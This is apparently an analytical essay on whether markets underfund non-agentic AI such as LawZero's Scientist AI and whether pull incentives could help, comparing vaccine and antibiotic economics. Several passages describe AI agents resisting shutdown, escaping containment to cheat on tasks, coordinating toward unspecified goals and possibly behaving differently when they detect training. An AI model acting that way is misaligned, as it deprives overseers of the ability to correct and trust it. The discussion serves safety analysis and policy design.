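# Why markets underfund non-agentic AI, and whether pull incentives could help

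## The question and the economics it rests on

AI companies once sold mostly systems that answer questions, but they increasingly sell systems that carry out work. Suppose a freight company's deliveries often run late. It can buy a system that rebooks lorries, writes to customers and issues refunds by itself, or one that explains the delays and leaves the rest to staff. The rebooking system saves wages, so the company will pay well for it. Some AI researchers think the explaining system is safer for the public because it pursues no goals. If they are right, everybody benefits from the lower risk, but the price the freight company pays doesn't reflect that benefit.

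Private investors may therefore put too little money into AI that only explains and predicts. A government or foundation could try to correct this by promising to pay for results. Several governments have done so for new antibiotics, the best-known example of a valuable product that markets neglect, but little has been written on doing the same for AI. In 2026 the Center for Global Development, a think tank, offered donors with new AI fortunes a list of such promises worth $10 billion to $12 billion. The list included antivirals, water sensors and a vaccine to reduce methane from livestock, but nothing meant to change which kind of AI gets built.

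### Agents and non-agentic AI

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions with little human direction. For example, a coding agent given a bug report reads the program, edits it, runs the tests and tries again until they pass.

Non-agentic AI answers questions, predicts or explains, and has no goals of its own about what happens next. One example is a model that only estimates the chance that a molecule will bind to a protein.

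The definition of an agent is close to common usage. The glossary in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) also defines agents by their pursuit of goals with little or no human oversight. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, requires an agent to do most tasks independently, though it may still turn to a person for critical decisions, and to be able to break a broad objective such as "make money" into subgoals.

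The boundary between agentic and non-agentic AI is blurry. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to it). The paper's non-agentic design, Scientist AI, is now the main project of LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit that aims to limit goal-directedness and affordances while pursuing intelligence. A sliding scale is awkward for a funder, who must eventually decide whether to pay.

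### Returns, externalities and public goods

The private return on an innovation is what its maker earns from it, while the social return is its value to everyone, including the maker. A beekeeper's private return is the money she makes from honey. The social return also includes the value of the extra apples her neighbor grows because her bees pollinate his trees.

The pollination is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the sale. Factory smoke that dirties a neighbour's washing is a harmful one. Bengio and colleagues describe something similar in AI, where companies competing for the commercial value of the most capable systems raise the risk of catastrophe for everyone. If that risk is real, the price of an AI agent leaves out part of its cost.

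A public good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that the supplier cannot keep out people who have not paid. A lighthouse is the usual example, since its light reaches every passing ship. A lower risk of AI catastrophe would be a public good in this sense, but a non-agentic AI model would not, because its owner can charge for access. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) uses the phrase more loosely, for a technology that humanity ought to manage for the common benefit. The economist's narrower meaning is more useful here because whatever a model's owner can sell already has a market, so only the unsold part of the benefit gives a funder a reason to step in.

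Knowledge is partly a public good too. A knowledge spillover occurs when others profit from what one innovator learned, as when a carmaker takes apart a rival's new battery and copies the design. One firm bears all the costs of a new solution, while competitors get some of the gains by imitating it or waiting for the patent to expire (Stanford Graduate School of Business, *The Five Best Policies to Promote Innovation*). Theory therefore predicts that market economies will underprovide innovation, and evidence from the United States and other advanced economies supports the prediction (Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams, 2019, *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation*). Van Reenen (2022) puts the social return to innovation at three or more times the private return. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) reports estimates of £5 to £20 of social value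 for each £1 spent.

These figures cover research and development in general, so they support funding non-agentic AI less strongly than they appear to. Research on agents has spillovers too, and an average multiplier of three or more is a reason to fund more research of every kind. Steering means changing the kind of technology developed rather than the total amount. It would be justified only if the unpaid benefits of non-agentic AI were larger than those of agents, or if agents caused harms that non-agentic AI does not.

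### When a low return is a market failure

A low return is not by itself a market failure. An umbrella shop in a desert earns little because few people there want umbrellas, so there is no case for subsidising it.

Whether markets underfund a project depends on its cost *c*, its private return *p* and its social return *s*, net of harms to outsiders. Investors fund the project when *p* > *c*, but society gains from it whenever *s* > *c*. Markets underfund it when *p* < *c* < *s*.

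A hypothetical project costs $10 million and would earn investors $6 million. If its social return is $8 million, investors are right not to fund it. If its social return is $30 million, not funding it is a market failure, which a reward of slightly more than $4 million would fix. If the project would instead earn $15 million and have a social return of $100 million, the gap between private and social returns is much wider, but investors would fund it anyway. A reward would only increase the owner's profit. It would have no additionality, which is economists' term for the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the incentive.

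The same arithmetic applies to harm. An agent that costs $10 million to develop and earns $15 million, while imposing $7 million of risk on outsiders, has a social return of $8 million. Investors will fund it even though society loses $2 million. Paying someone else to build a safer product reduces that loss only if it replaces the agent.

Low spending on non-agentic AI is weak evidence that markets underfund it. Investors may be passing over a large benefit to society that no one would pay them for. Or they may have noticed that customers want finished work more than explanations, or that an agent explains just as well while doing the job. Even if the unpaid benefit is real, it may be too small to justify a scheme to fund it. The economist Chris Snyder, interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Shape a Market*, said that a funder facing uncertain costs and a modest social benefit might do better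 not to run a scheme.

### The gap for COVID-19 vaccines

Economists have measured both returns for COVID-19 vaccines. The Center for Global Development writes that the ability to produce three billion courses a year was worth an estimated $5,800 a course to the world, while buyers paid $6 to $40.

The $5,800 comes from Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*. They assumed that the pandemic did $1 trillion of harm a month, counting lost output, health and education. In their model, factories for three billion vaccine courses a year would avoid $17.4 trillion of that harm, or $5,800 for each course of annual capacity.

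That is an average, but a funder deciding whether to buy more needs to know the value of an additional course, which was much lower. Castillo and colleagues valued a further billion courses of yearly capacity at $989 a course if it came online in April 2021 and $576 if in July. Even the lower figure is more than fourteen times the highest price in their range.

Later estimates gave different figures, but the gap remained large. *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) estimated a value of about $6,200 a course, compared with prices of $4 to $60. The same team produced the 2021 study, so the agreement is not very surprising. Fink worked separately and, in *Calculating private and social returns to COVID-19 vaccine innovation*, found a social benefit of $70.5 trillion, 887 times the private benefit.

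Firms made the vaccines anyway, with a great deal of public money behind them, but they built too little capacity, too slowly. The American programme Operation Warp Speed spent $18 billion on six vaccine candidates, while a model that Athey and colleagues cite recommended spending more than three times as much, spread over 27 candidates. A higher price would not have fixed all of this because, as Athey and colleagues point out, a firm that gets the same price whether it delivers in a month or in a year gets no reward for speed. Rewards for AI would likewise have to pay for what the market does not. A prize for the best scientific predictions would lead to better predictions, possibly without improving safety at all.

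The Center for Global Development gives four reasons for gaps of this kind:

- Benefits reach people who never buy the product.
- Imitators compete the returns away.
- A few large buyers, usually governments, bargain prices down too far.
- Political and social pressure holds prices down, particularly in a crisis.

Imitation and benefits to non-buyers both have plausible counterparts in AI. The price pressures look more specific to medicine, since AI companies sell to many private customers. The larger difference is that AI's safety benefits are harder to measure. Economists could value a vaccine course because they had figures for deaths, output and school closures, but Bengio and colleagues write that the likelihood of the catastrophes that worry them is very hard to establish. Non-agentic AI may well have a safety benefit that its developers aren't paid for, but nobody has a figure for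 it comparable to the $5,800 for a vaccine course.

### Push and pull

Funders can try to close such a gap with push funding or pull incentives. Push funding, such as a grant, pays for research effort in advance, and the researcher keeps the money whether or not the work succeeds. A pull incentive is a promise to pay only if someone delivers a specified result. Snyder notes that the ordinary commercial market is the most familiar pull, since whoever builds a much better car battery will find customers. Prizes and purchase commitments add to that pull where customers are poor or ignore the effects on others. The Center for Global Development recommends pull when a funder knows what it needs but not who can best supply it. But Castillo and colleagues warn that paying only for success can make a government pay more, because firms know more than the government does about their own costs and chances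 of success. Economists who study innovation also don't recommend pull by default. Bloom and colleagues judged R&D tax credits and direct public funding the most productive tools in the short run, and both mainly pay for effort.

### The argument under test

The case for using pull incentives to steer AI investment draws on AI safety research, the economics of innovation and the record of drug policy. It depends on six premises, all of which must be true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be only about 26 percent. The following sections test each premise in turn.

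1. **A useful and safer class of non-agentic AI exists.** Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove that under stated assumptions training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Their proof leaves out deliberate misuse and honest mistakes, and they specify one central step, the preparation of the training data, only as a list of requirements. Usefulness is a separate matter, and customers will have a view on it.

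2. **Private investment in it is below what society would want.** Low spending is not enough to show this. Someone has to argue that the next dollar would be worth more than a dollar to society as a whole.

3. **The cause is unpaid benefit that a reward could supply.** If the main obstacle is that nobody yet knows how to build a competitive system, grants may suit the problem better than a prize at the end.

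4. **Pull incentives raise the research they target.** The evidence comes from vaccines, antibiotics and a few other technologies. Much of it concerns products that firms were already developing when the money appeared, which makes additionality hard to judge.

5. **The target can be specified and checked.** A vaccine maker can show trial results. The absence of hidden goals is much harder to demonstrate, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues themselves warn that unintended goal-seeking may not be detectable in what a system says.

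6. **The new investment would draw effort away from agents and not feed them.** There is reason for doubt in the proposal itself. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues want Scientist AI to serve, among other uses, as a guardrail, a system that judges another AI's proposed action and can block it. A good guardrail would make agents easier to sell. They also describe how someone could turn the predictor into an agent, by asking it what to do to reach a goal and feeding back what happens after each action. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the nonprofit says that its current research is heading towards agentic extensions of the predictor.

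## What non-agentic AI is and why it might be safer

The case for steering investment toward non-agentic AI starts from the claim that people can build useful AI that pursues no goals, and that such AI would be safer than agents. Narrow examples already exist, such as models that predict the shapes of proteins. Nobody has yet built a general-purpose version, and LawZero's Scientist AI is probably the most detailed plan for one.

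### The three components of agency

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues name three components of agency: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, illustrates affordances by contrasting a scale, which can only display weights, with a language model connected to the internet, which can send emails and run code.

A system is goal-directed if it favours one outcome over another when all else is equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it picks moves that lead to wins over ones that lead to losses, while a spam filter that only learns to match its examples is not. But if the filter's developers count missed spam twice as heavily as legitimate mail wrongly blocked, they have built in a preference, so many harmless programs are slightly goal-directed by this definition.

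Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues claim that an AI needs all three components to be dangerous in the way they fear, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control of it. Fornasiere and colleagues claim only that removing one substantially reduces the risk.

The claim that non-agentic AI is safer is easier to defend than the claim that it is safe, because users can give a system ways to act that it lacks on its own. For example, a program that only prints text can still persuade a reader to do something. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) allows for this by counting some systems that can only answer questions as agents. LawZero hopes that restricting two components of agency instead of one will leave some protection if one restriction fails.

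These researchers worry about goals because a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and gains resources. A goal-directed system may therefore resist shutdown even if nobody gave it a goal of surviving. Developers can also create goals by accident when they train language models to imitate people, who have goals, and then reward the answers that human raters like. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. These incidents are good evidence that agents can be dangerous, but much weaker evidence that non-agentic AI would be safe, since nobody has tested a non-agentic system of similar ability.

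### How it differs from narrow AI, tool AI and oracles

Narrow AI covers only one domain, but it can still be agentic. A self-driving car, for example, chooses how to steer to reach a destination. A general-purpose predictor would cover many domains without pursuing a goal.

"Tool AI" loosely means AI that people use to do a task themselves instead of handing the task over to it. The term describes how people use a system more than how the system works. The same model can answer an analyst's questions in one product and run an agent in another.

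Bengio, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their design resembles an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Earlier researchers who studied oracles mostly asked how to contain a superintelligence that might already have goals, whereas LawZero wants a training method that is unlikely to produce goals.

Keeping a human in the loop means a person approves an AI's actions before they take effect. This limits what an agent can do, but the agent still chooses the plan and may also choose what the person sees.

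### How Scientist AI would work

Scientist AI has two main parts. An explainer proposes hypotheses, and a predictor gives the probability that a statement is true. (Fornasiere and colleagues call them the generator and the estimator.)

**Labelling the data.** Ordinary language models learn from raw text, in which truths, lies and mistakes look alike. Before training, LawZero would rewrite the text so that each claim names its source. For example, it would change the false claim "The Sun revolves around the Earth" to the true claim "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth". The exceptions would be direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements, which it would state as plain facts. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine someone flooding the internet with text saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model would become more likely to repeat the claim, while Scientist AI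 would only learn more about the people who make it.

Whenever someone claims X, the explainer must include "X is true" among the possible explanations, which might also include that the author lied or copied an error. Suppose a hundred separate clinics report that a drug lowers blood pressure. The hypothesis that the drug works explains all the reports, whereas a hundred unrelated mistakes would be a far more complicated explanation. The system can therefore come to believe that the drug works even if its data contain no statement about this marked as fact.

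**Weighing the hypotheses.** The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities that a perfect reasoner would reach from given starting beliefs and data. For each theory,

weight after seeing the data ∝ weight before × probability of the data if the theory is true.

Shorter theories start with more weight. Each additional bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting weight, so ten additional bits cut that weight by a factor of 1,024. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues expect this to count against theories with a hidden agenda, because describing the agenda takes additional bits.

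The predictor then averages over the theories. Suppose two theories fit a drug's test results equally well and have equal weight. The drug will damage the livers of 20 percent of patients if the first theory is right, and none if the second is. The predictor should report a 10 percent risk of liver damage. A system that settled on the second theory would report zero risk, and a guardrail relying on it would let the drug through.

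**Ignoring the consequences.** A forecast can change what it forecasts. Suppose a well-known AI puts a bank's chance of failing this month at 5 percent. Depositors stay calm, and 5 percent turns out to be about right. If the AI had published 90 percent, depositors would have rushed to withdraw their money, and 90 percent would have been about right too. Developers who rewarded the AI for how accurate its published forecasts turned out to be could end up training it to make the world more predictable.

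LawZero proposes consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards or penalises a predictor for the effects of its answers. Developers train it on a fixed dataset, and they must not choose between two versions by checking which one's published forecasts came true. Later events can enter the data for a future version, but only as ordinary observations. The predictor still learns to forecast the effects of its own answers, as it forecasts anything else.

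Bengio, Richardson and colleagues define the idea formally. If two possible futures are equally likely under the system's starting beliefs, swapping them should not change how training proceeds. This rules out many kinds of steering, but not all. In their example, a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step, partly influenced by published forecasts. A predictor that always nudged the number towards +10 would fail the test, because it would treat +10 differently from −10. One that always nudged it back to zero would pass, because swapping positive and negative values leaves zero unchanged.

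A separate program uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing each answer would raise the chance of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

### The safety bound

Training a neural network is partly random, so the same method can produce many different predictors. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues ask how likely the method is to produce a dangerous one.

The designers first name a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even behind its guardrail, raises the odds of that event by more than a limit the designers set. The theorem is then

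probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If a vast number of untrained, random predictors were sorted into narrow bands by training error, *R* would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. *C* is the most that training can multiply the share within a band. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

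The paper predicts that *R* will be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Its example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 healthy users, the guardrail might have to wrongly let through 100 critical messages to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000.

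This figure is only an illustration, and it depends almost entirely on the assumption that the errors are independent. A single flaw, such as underrating slow psychological harm, might cause all 10,000 errors at once. The dangerous share would then be the share of predictors with that flaw, which could be as high as one in 100. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but without it someone has to show in another way that *R* is small.

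They expect *C* to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors. The training could still favour them by accident, if they share some feature that it rewards.

Once the reader grants that *C* is limited, the proof takes only a few lines. The assumptions therefore carry almost all the weight:

- Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of training error.
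- Training does not make them much more common.
- No information about the consequences of answers reaches the training process.
- Nobody has chosen the data or the starting beliefs in order to steer the outcome.

The guardrail also has to work over a series of answers. Suppose it allows any answer that raises the odds of the harm by no more than 1 percent. If the increases compounded, a thousand such answers could multiply the odds by about 21,000. According to the paper, designers must check or assume that this doesn't happen. Even if the assumption about *C* is wrong, the predictor approaches the ideal Bayesian reasoner with enough computing power. But safety would still depend on the guardrail, and this result gives no protection before training gets close to the ideal.

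Nobody can calculate *R* or *C* directly in practice, but the paper proposes tests. Researchers could train many predictors from different random starting points, then search for dangerous ones among those with similar training errors. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but this test could not prove the claim. Researchers could also check whether the predictor separates truth from opinion by asking it whether a claim is true and whether people say it is, and by checking that it gives paraphrases and translations the same probability.

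The theorem covers only goals that form inside the predictor. It does not cover misuse, honest mistakes, agents that someone builds on top of the predictor, groups of interacting predictors, or dangers that the data do not reveal. LawZero nevertheless announced the paper by saying that "there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That may be true of hidden goals, but greater accuracy may well increase the risk of misuse, since a more accurate predictor is more helpful to someone planning an attack.

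### Hard cases

A protein-structure model takes a sequence of amino acids and predicts the protein's shape. It is very useful and is non-agentic by any of these definitions.

**A base language model** is trained only to continue text, so Bengio, Cohen and colleagues do not consider it goal-directed. But much of the text it learned from was written by people pursuing goals. If a user gives it the opening of a fraudster's email, it will continue as a fraudster might. It may also do something like planning as it produces the text, and *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* points out that the output may not reveal this.

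A chatbot is usually a base model trained further on people's ratings of its answers. This training rewards answers for their effect on the reader, which consequence invariance rules out. An ordinary chatbot therefore doesn't fit LawZero's idea of non-agentic AI, even if it only answers questions. A buyer would find it hard to tell a chatbot from a Scientist AI, since the two could give the same answer to most questions.

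Definitions differ on whether a research assistant with search is agentic. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) classes a question-answering system as agentic if it directs itself towards a goal or has access to an outside environment. An assistant that splits up a question, searches the web and decides when it has read enough does both. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues would allow a predictor to use search results if the searches serve only to make the current answer more accurate, and if developers never train the predictor on the effects of its searches. A separate program with rules that people can audit would send the searches. Two assistants that look identical to their users could thus be classed differently.

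A guardrail that blocks actions influences events. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. A predictor forecasts what the patch would do, and another layer compares the forecast with safety limits that people set in advance. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues accept that a guardrail is designed to respond to consequences. Although the agent is still agentic, they count the predictor as non-agentic because the preference for avoiding harm sits in a rule that anyone with access can read.

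### Turning a predictor into a planner

The hardest case is a predictor that someone asks again and again which action would most likely achieve X.

Suppose the freight company from the previous section wants a delivery to reach Lyon by Friday. It writes a short program that lists ten possible next steps, such as changing the lorry or paying for a night driver. For each one, the program asks the predictor how likely the delivery is to arrive on time if the company takes that step. It carries out the step with the highest probability, adds the result to its notes and starts again. In symbols, it picks the action *a* that maximises

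*Q*(goal | history, do(*a*)),

where *Q* is the predictor's probability and "do" means that someone carries out the action, as opposed to merely observing it.

The company now has an agent, though it hasn't retrained the predictor, which still only answers questions. The program supplies the goal, the memory and the ability to act. It can also look further ahead. With ten options at each of five steps, there are 100,000 possible plans, and the program could run the predictor on every one.

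A loop that uses a predictor to choose plans can bring back some of the dangers of agents. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues warn that choosing the plans most likely to succeed may resemble training for reward, and may favour the same subgoals, such as gaining resources. If preventing people from switching the program off makes a plan more likely to succeed, an honest predictor will give that plan a higher probability, and the program will choose it even if no part of the system has survival as a goal.

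An agent of this kind might still be safer than today's agents. Its goal is written in code that people can read, and a guardrail can check every step. But the safety bound doesn't cover the agent, and a better predictor would make it a more capable planner.

LawZero could try to prevent the conversion by restricting access. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version might need only two limits, which would allow only factual questions and bar questions about the behaviour of agents. Another copy of the system would screen out harmful queries. These limits would stop someone from asking what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug. They would probably not stop the freight company, which asks only whether a delivery will arrive. Companies could still build planners for any goal that the harm filter lets through.

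### Objections and replies

**Someone still has to choose among self-fulfilling forecasts.** For the bank, forecasts of 5 percent and 90 percent would both prove accurate once published. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that a predictor scored on real outcomes could pick whichever answer suited it, and proposes having it return a set of answers instead. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues reply that they never score the predictor on such outcomes, and that the program around it would choose between the forecasts by published rules, such as preferring the less harmful one. People could then inspect how the choice is made, but somebody would still have to decide what happens to the bank. The reply also depends on the predictor accurately predicting what would happen if it published each number, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem.

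Some critics argue that science requires action, so an AI that cannot experiment will understand the world less well than one that can. For example, records may show that patients who took a drug recovered more often, but doctors may have given it to the healthier patients. More records of the same kind won't show whether the drug helped, but a trial that assigns it at random can.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues answer that the system can design experiments for people to run. It would consider several theories at once and suggest the experiment likely to best distinguish between them, and the results would go into its data. This is a good answer to the claim that non-agentic AI cannot contribute to new science, but a weaker one to the claim that agents will do science faster, since an agent that runs its own laboratory doesn't have to wait for anyone. How much the delay matters probably depends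 on the field. A day spent waiting for a person's approval matters little in a three-year drug trial, but it might matter in software research.

**The predictor's neural network could encode beliefs, or even goals, that never appear in its answers.** Bengio, Richardson and colleagues reply that the explainer has to put its reasoning into words, and that training penalises explanations that do not support their conclusions. They admit that this solves only part of the problem, because some of what a network represents may be impossible to put into words. They rely on the safety bound for the rest, so their reply to this objection is only as sound as the assumptions about *R* and *C*.

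**"X is true" may come to mean "experts would say X".** In history or politics, nearly all the data are claims, with few direct measurements to anchor statements of the form "X is true". The predictor might then learn to present expert opinion as fact. The proposal rests on the assumption, still to be tested, that real facts will win out because they explain many claims at once. That seems plausible for the boiling point of water, but less so for the causes of a war, where many sources share the same bias.

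**Someone has to define harm.** The guardrail checks only for the harmful event that its designers specified. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues concede that a definition that could withstand a system searching for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that their own definition can be imperfect because the predictor has no goal that would lead it to search for loopholes. But a planner built on the predictor might still find them by picking the plan that scores best.

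### Results so far

Nobody appears to have published results from a trained Scientist AI. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues present a theoretical case and leave testing to future work. LawZero's research page describes an experimental study of ordinary language models. The researchers disturbed the internal activity of models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters while the models processed a sentence, then asked them which sentence it was. The models could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Since developers use one of these disturbances in training, a model might be able to detect when it is in training and behave differently then. This is a reason to worry about current models, but it provides little evidence about whether Scientist AI would work.

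The project is at an early stage. In July 2026, LawZero announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero would use to train and evaluate core components at scale. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had tried the relevant methods for finding theories only on specialised problems with short theories, and had not yet shown that they scale up.

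The full design would also have to be trained from scratch, because existing language models have already learned to imitate people. In the short term, LawZero plans to adapt existing models as guardrails. These could be useful soon, but the safety bound would not apply to them. A funder who wants results within a few years might therefore pay for something quite different from the system described in the safety case.

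### What a funder could treat as a separate product

Narrow scientific predictors are the easiest class of non-agentic AI to recognise, because a funder can see their inputs and outputs and test their predictions against measurements. But these models were never the main safety concern, so paying for more of them would help science more than safety. They would improve safety mainly if they replaced general-purpose agents in some line of work.

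A general-purpose predictor without goals would better fit the safety argument. A funder could not identify one from its answers, because a chatbot with hidden preferences might give the same answers. The funder would need to see the training data, the training objective and the rule the developers used to choose the final version. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say that consequence invariance is difficult to certify from behaviour, so the funder would be paying for evidence about how the developers built the system. Whether a contract can specify such evidence depends on its design.

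"AI that only answers questions" would be a poor category to fund because it includes ordinary chatbots and excludes a careful predictor that looks things up. A funder who buys a predictor also cannot assume that it will stay non-agentic, because any customer with access can use a short program to turn it into an agent. At most, a funder can treat the predictor as a separate component and attach conditions to how people use it.

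The first premise therefore holds for narrow models but remains unproven for general ones. There is a serious argument that a general predictor could be free of hidden goals, but no working system exists to test it on. A reward designed on the assumption that such a system is close could go unclaimed for years, or could go to a chatbot relabelled as non-agentic.

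## Why new antibiotics lose money

Antibiotic resistance directly caused about 1.27 million deaths in 2019 and contributed to another 3.7 million (McDonnell, Dissanayake et al., 2024, *The Economics of Antibiotic Resistance*). A drug that killed resistant bacteria would be worth a lot to society, yet companies that develop new antibiotics tend to lose money, and some have gone bankrupt soon after winning approval. Several things hold sales down, and not all of them are market failures, though economists usually describe the problem that way. A market failure would make antibiotics a good precedent for paying for results.

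### Overuse and undersupply

Every course of antibiotics kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. In one laboratory experiment, bacteria evolved within 11 days to survive a drug at 3,000 times the concentration that had previously killed them.

McDonnell and colleagues describe working antibiotics as a common pool, meaning a resource that anyone can draw on and that shrinks with use, like a fishing ground. A fisherman who holds back mostly leaves more fish for his rivals, so everyone overfishes. Similarly, a patient who takes an antibiotic for a cold suffers almost none of the harm from the resistance it causes. Up to half of antibiotic prescriptions are unnecessary or inappropriate, and farms use over 70 percent of the antibiotics that matter for human medicine.

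Too few new antibiotics are being developed to replace the old ones. The World Health Organization (WHO) counted 77 antimicrobial projects in clinical trials in 2022, only 27 of them aimed at the bacteria it considers most urgent, as Evans, Meyer and Conti (2024) report in *Sizing A Market Entry Reward for the Development of New Antibiotics*. The number of large companies developing antibiotics fell from 18 in 1990 to six in 2020. Many of the drugs that are approved aren't very new. Of 13 antibiotics that American regulators licensed between 2017 and 2023, 10 belonged to classes that some bacteria could already resist, according to Wells, Alas Portillo and colleagues (2025) in *Historicising the "Empty Pipeline"*. They add that the WHO's 2024 review still found too little innovation to meet public health needs.

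If doctors prescribe fewer antibiotics, existing drugs stay effective longer, but companies expect to sell less of the next one. Rewarding companies for developing new antibiotics doesn't stop people from overusing them.

A third problem is poor access to existing drugs. Almost 90 percent of the 1.27 million deaths were in low- and middle-income countries, and McDonnell and colleagues write that the vast majority of resistant infections still respond to some existing drug. Many of these patients probably died because they couldn't get an effective one in time, so the death toll overstates what new antibiotics alone could achieve.

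Researchers disagree about how much of the shortage has scientific causes. McDonnell and colleagues point out that all antibiotics so far attack bacteria in one of five ways, and that scientists have probably already found many of the natural ones. Evans and colleagues think antibiotics are no riskier to develop than other drugs, and that low sales put investors off. In *Antibiotics Are an Economic Failure*, Burnett argues that AI has seemingly made it easy to discover new molecules. If so, money matters even more, because a promising molecule still has to go through years of expensive trials.

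### Why sales are low

A course of antibiotics usually lasts between 3 and 21 days, while someone with diabetes may take a drug for life. Also, few patients need a new antibiotic. *Understanding Markets for Antimicrobial Drugs* (2023), a brief from ASPE, the policy office of the US health department, cites a study of infections with Gram-negative bacteria, which are especially hard to treat. Only about 1 percent of the cases were resistant to every first-line drug.

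A high price per course could make up for few patients and short courses, but American hospitals have a reason to avoid expensive drugs because they usually receive a fixed payment based on the patient's diagnosis. If a hospital receives $15,000 for a pneumonia patient, for example, choosing a $5,000 new drug over a $500 generic leaves it with $4,500 less. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, has increased its extra payments for some new antibiotics, but hospitals and companies told officials that these payments take a lot of paperwork to claim and may have little effect on which drug a hospital chooses.

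Choosing the generic makes sense if it works as well as the new drug, but often nobody knows whether it does. Companies usually test a new antibiotic in non-inferiority trials, which show only that it is not much worse than an existing drug. To show that it is better, they would need to enroll many patients with resistant infections, who are hard to find and often have other illnesses. Low sales may therefore be due as much to a lack of evidence as to a lack of money. But hospitals sometimes choose a cheap drug even when a better one exists. ASPE cites sales data showing that hospitals used colistin, an old antibiotic that can damage the kidneys, more often than newer drugs that had worked better and caused fewer side effects.

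Doctors also hold new antibiotics in reserve to slow resistance. They have the most reason to save the drugs that work best against resistant bacteria, so the best drugs may sell the least. Selling a drug widely doesn't secure the company's revenue either, because resistance then spreads and the drug stops working.

Holding drugs back also uses up the time when the company can charge a high price. *Analytical Framework for Examining the Value of Antibacterial Products* (Sertkaya, Eyraud and colleagues, 2014) assumes that sales take about 10 years to peak and that cheap copies arrive after 12. The company would then have only two or three years at peak sales before losing half its revenue.

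ASPE compared new antimicrobials (antibiotics and antifungals) with cancer drugs and with other drugs that patients take for short periods and hospitals buy out of the same fixed payments.

| Median per drug | Development and approval cost | Sales in first nine quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Antimicrobials | $1,507 million | $28 million |
| Comparable hospital drugs | $1,796 million | $33 million |
| Cancer drugs | $3,123 million | $272 million |

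Cancer drugs cost about twice as much to develop but brought in almost ten times as much in sales. The comparable hospital drugs sold only slightly better than the antimicrobials, even though doctors had no reason to save them for resistant infections. This suggests that short courses and hospital payment rules explain most of the early sales gap between antibiotics and cancer drugs. The sample was small, and it covered only about two years of sales, so holding antibiotics in reserve could matter more later.

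### Benefits that nobody pays for

New antibiotics are probably worth more to society than buyers pay for them. One reason is that a reserve antibiotic, like insurance, is valuable even when nobody uses it, but most health systems pay for antibiotics only when a patient takes them.

Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that resistance to an important drug will surge, and that having a replacement ready would then save $10 billion. The replacement is therefore worth $200 million a year to society, even in years when nobody takes it. Patents typically protect a drug for about ten years after launch, and there is an 82 percent chance that no surge comes in that time. If no surge comes, the company earns almost nothing for having the replacement ready.

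Antibiotics also benefit people who would otherwise have caught the infection. Suppose each patient in a hospital passes a resistant infection to an average of 0.8 others. One case then leads to an average of 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + … = 4 more. A drug that cures the first patient before the infection spreads prevents those later cases, but the hospital pays for only one course. Health systems also tend to judge a drug by its benefit to the patient who takes it. McDonnell and colleagues warn that the wider benefit is hard to measure because researchers often don't know what makes a particular resistant strain spread.

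*Capturing the Broader Value of Antibiotics*, from the research organisation OHE, lists five kinds of value that standard assessments can miss: spectrum, transmission, enablement, diversity and insurance. Enablement is the value of antibiotics to other treatments that depend on them. Many operations and cancer treatments would be much more dangerous if doctors couldn't treat the infections that follow.

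Longer patents would be a poor fix. They would keep prices high for longer, including for poor patients who need the drug, and the extra income would come too late to affect the company's decision much. To an investor who requires an 11 percent annual return, a dollar earned 20 years after launch is worth 12 cents at launch. A better fix would be to pay the company for having the drug available, however little of it doctors use.

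### A worked example

Drug companies decide whether to start a project by estimating its expected net present value, which is the expected income minus the expected costs. Later income and costs count for less because investors could earn a return elsewhere in the meantime. Outterson (2021), a law professor who runs an antibiotic funding programme, explains that a company should turn a project down if the value is negative or if it has better projects to fund.

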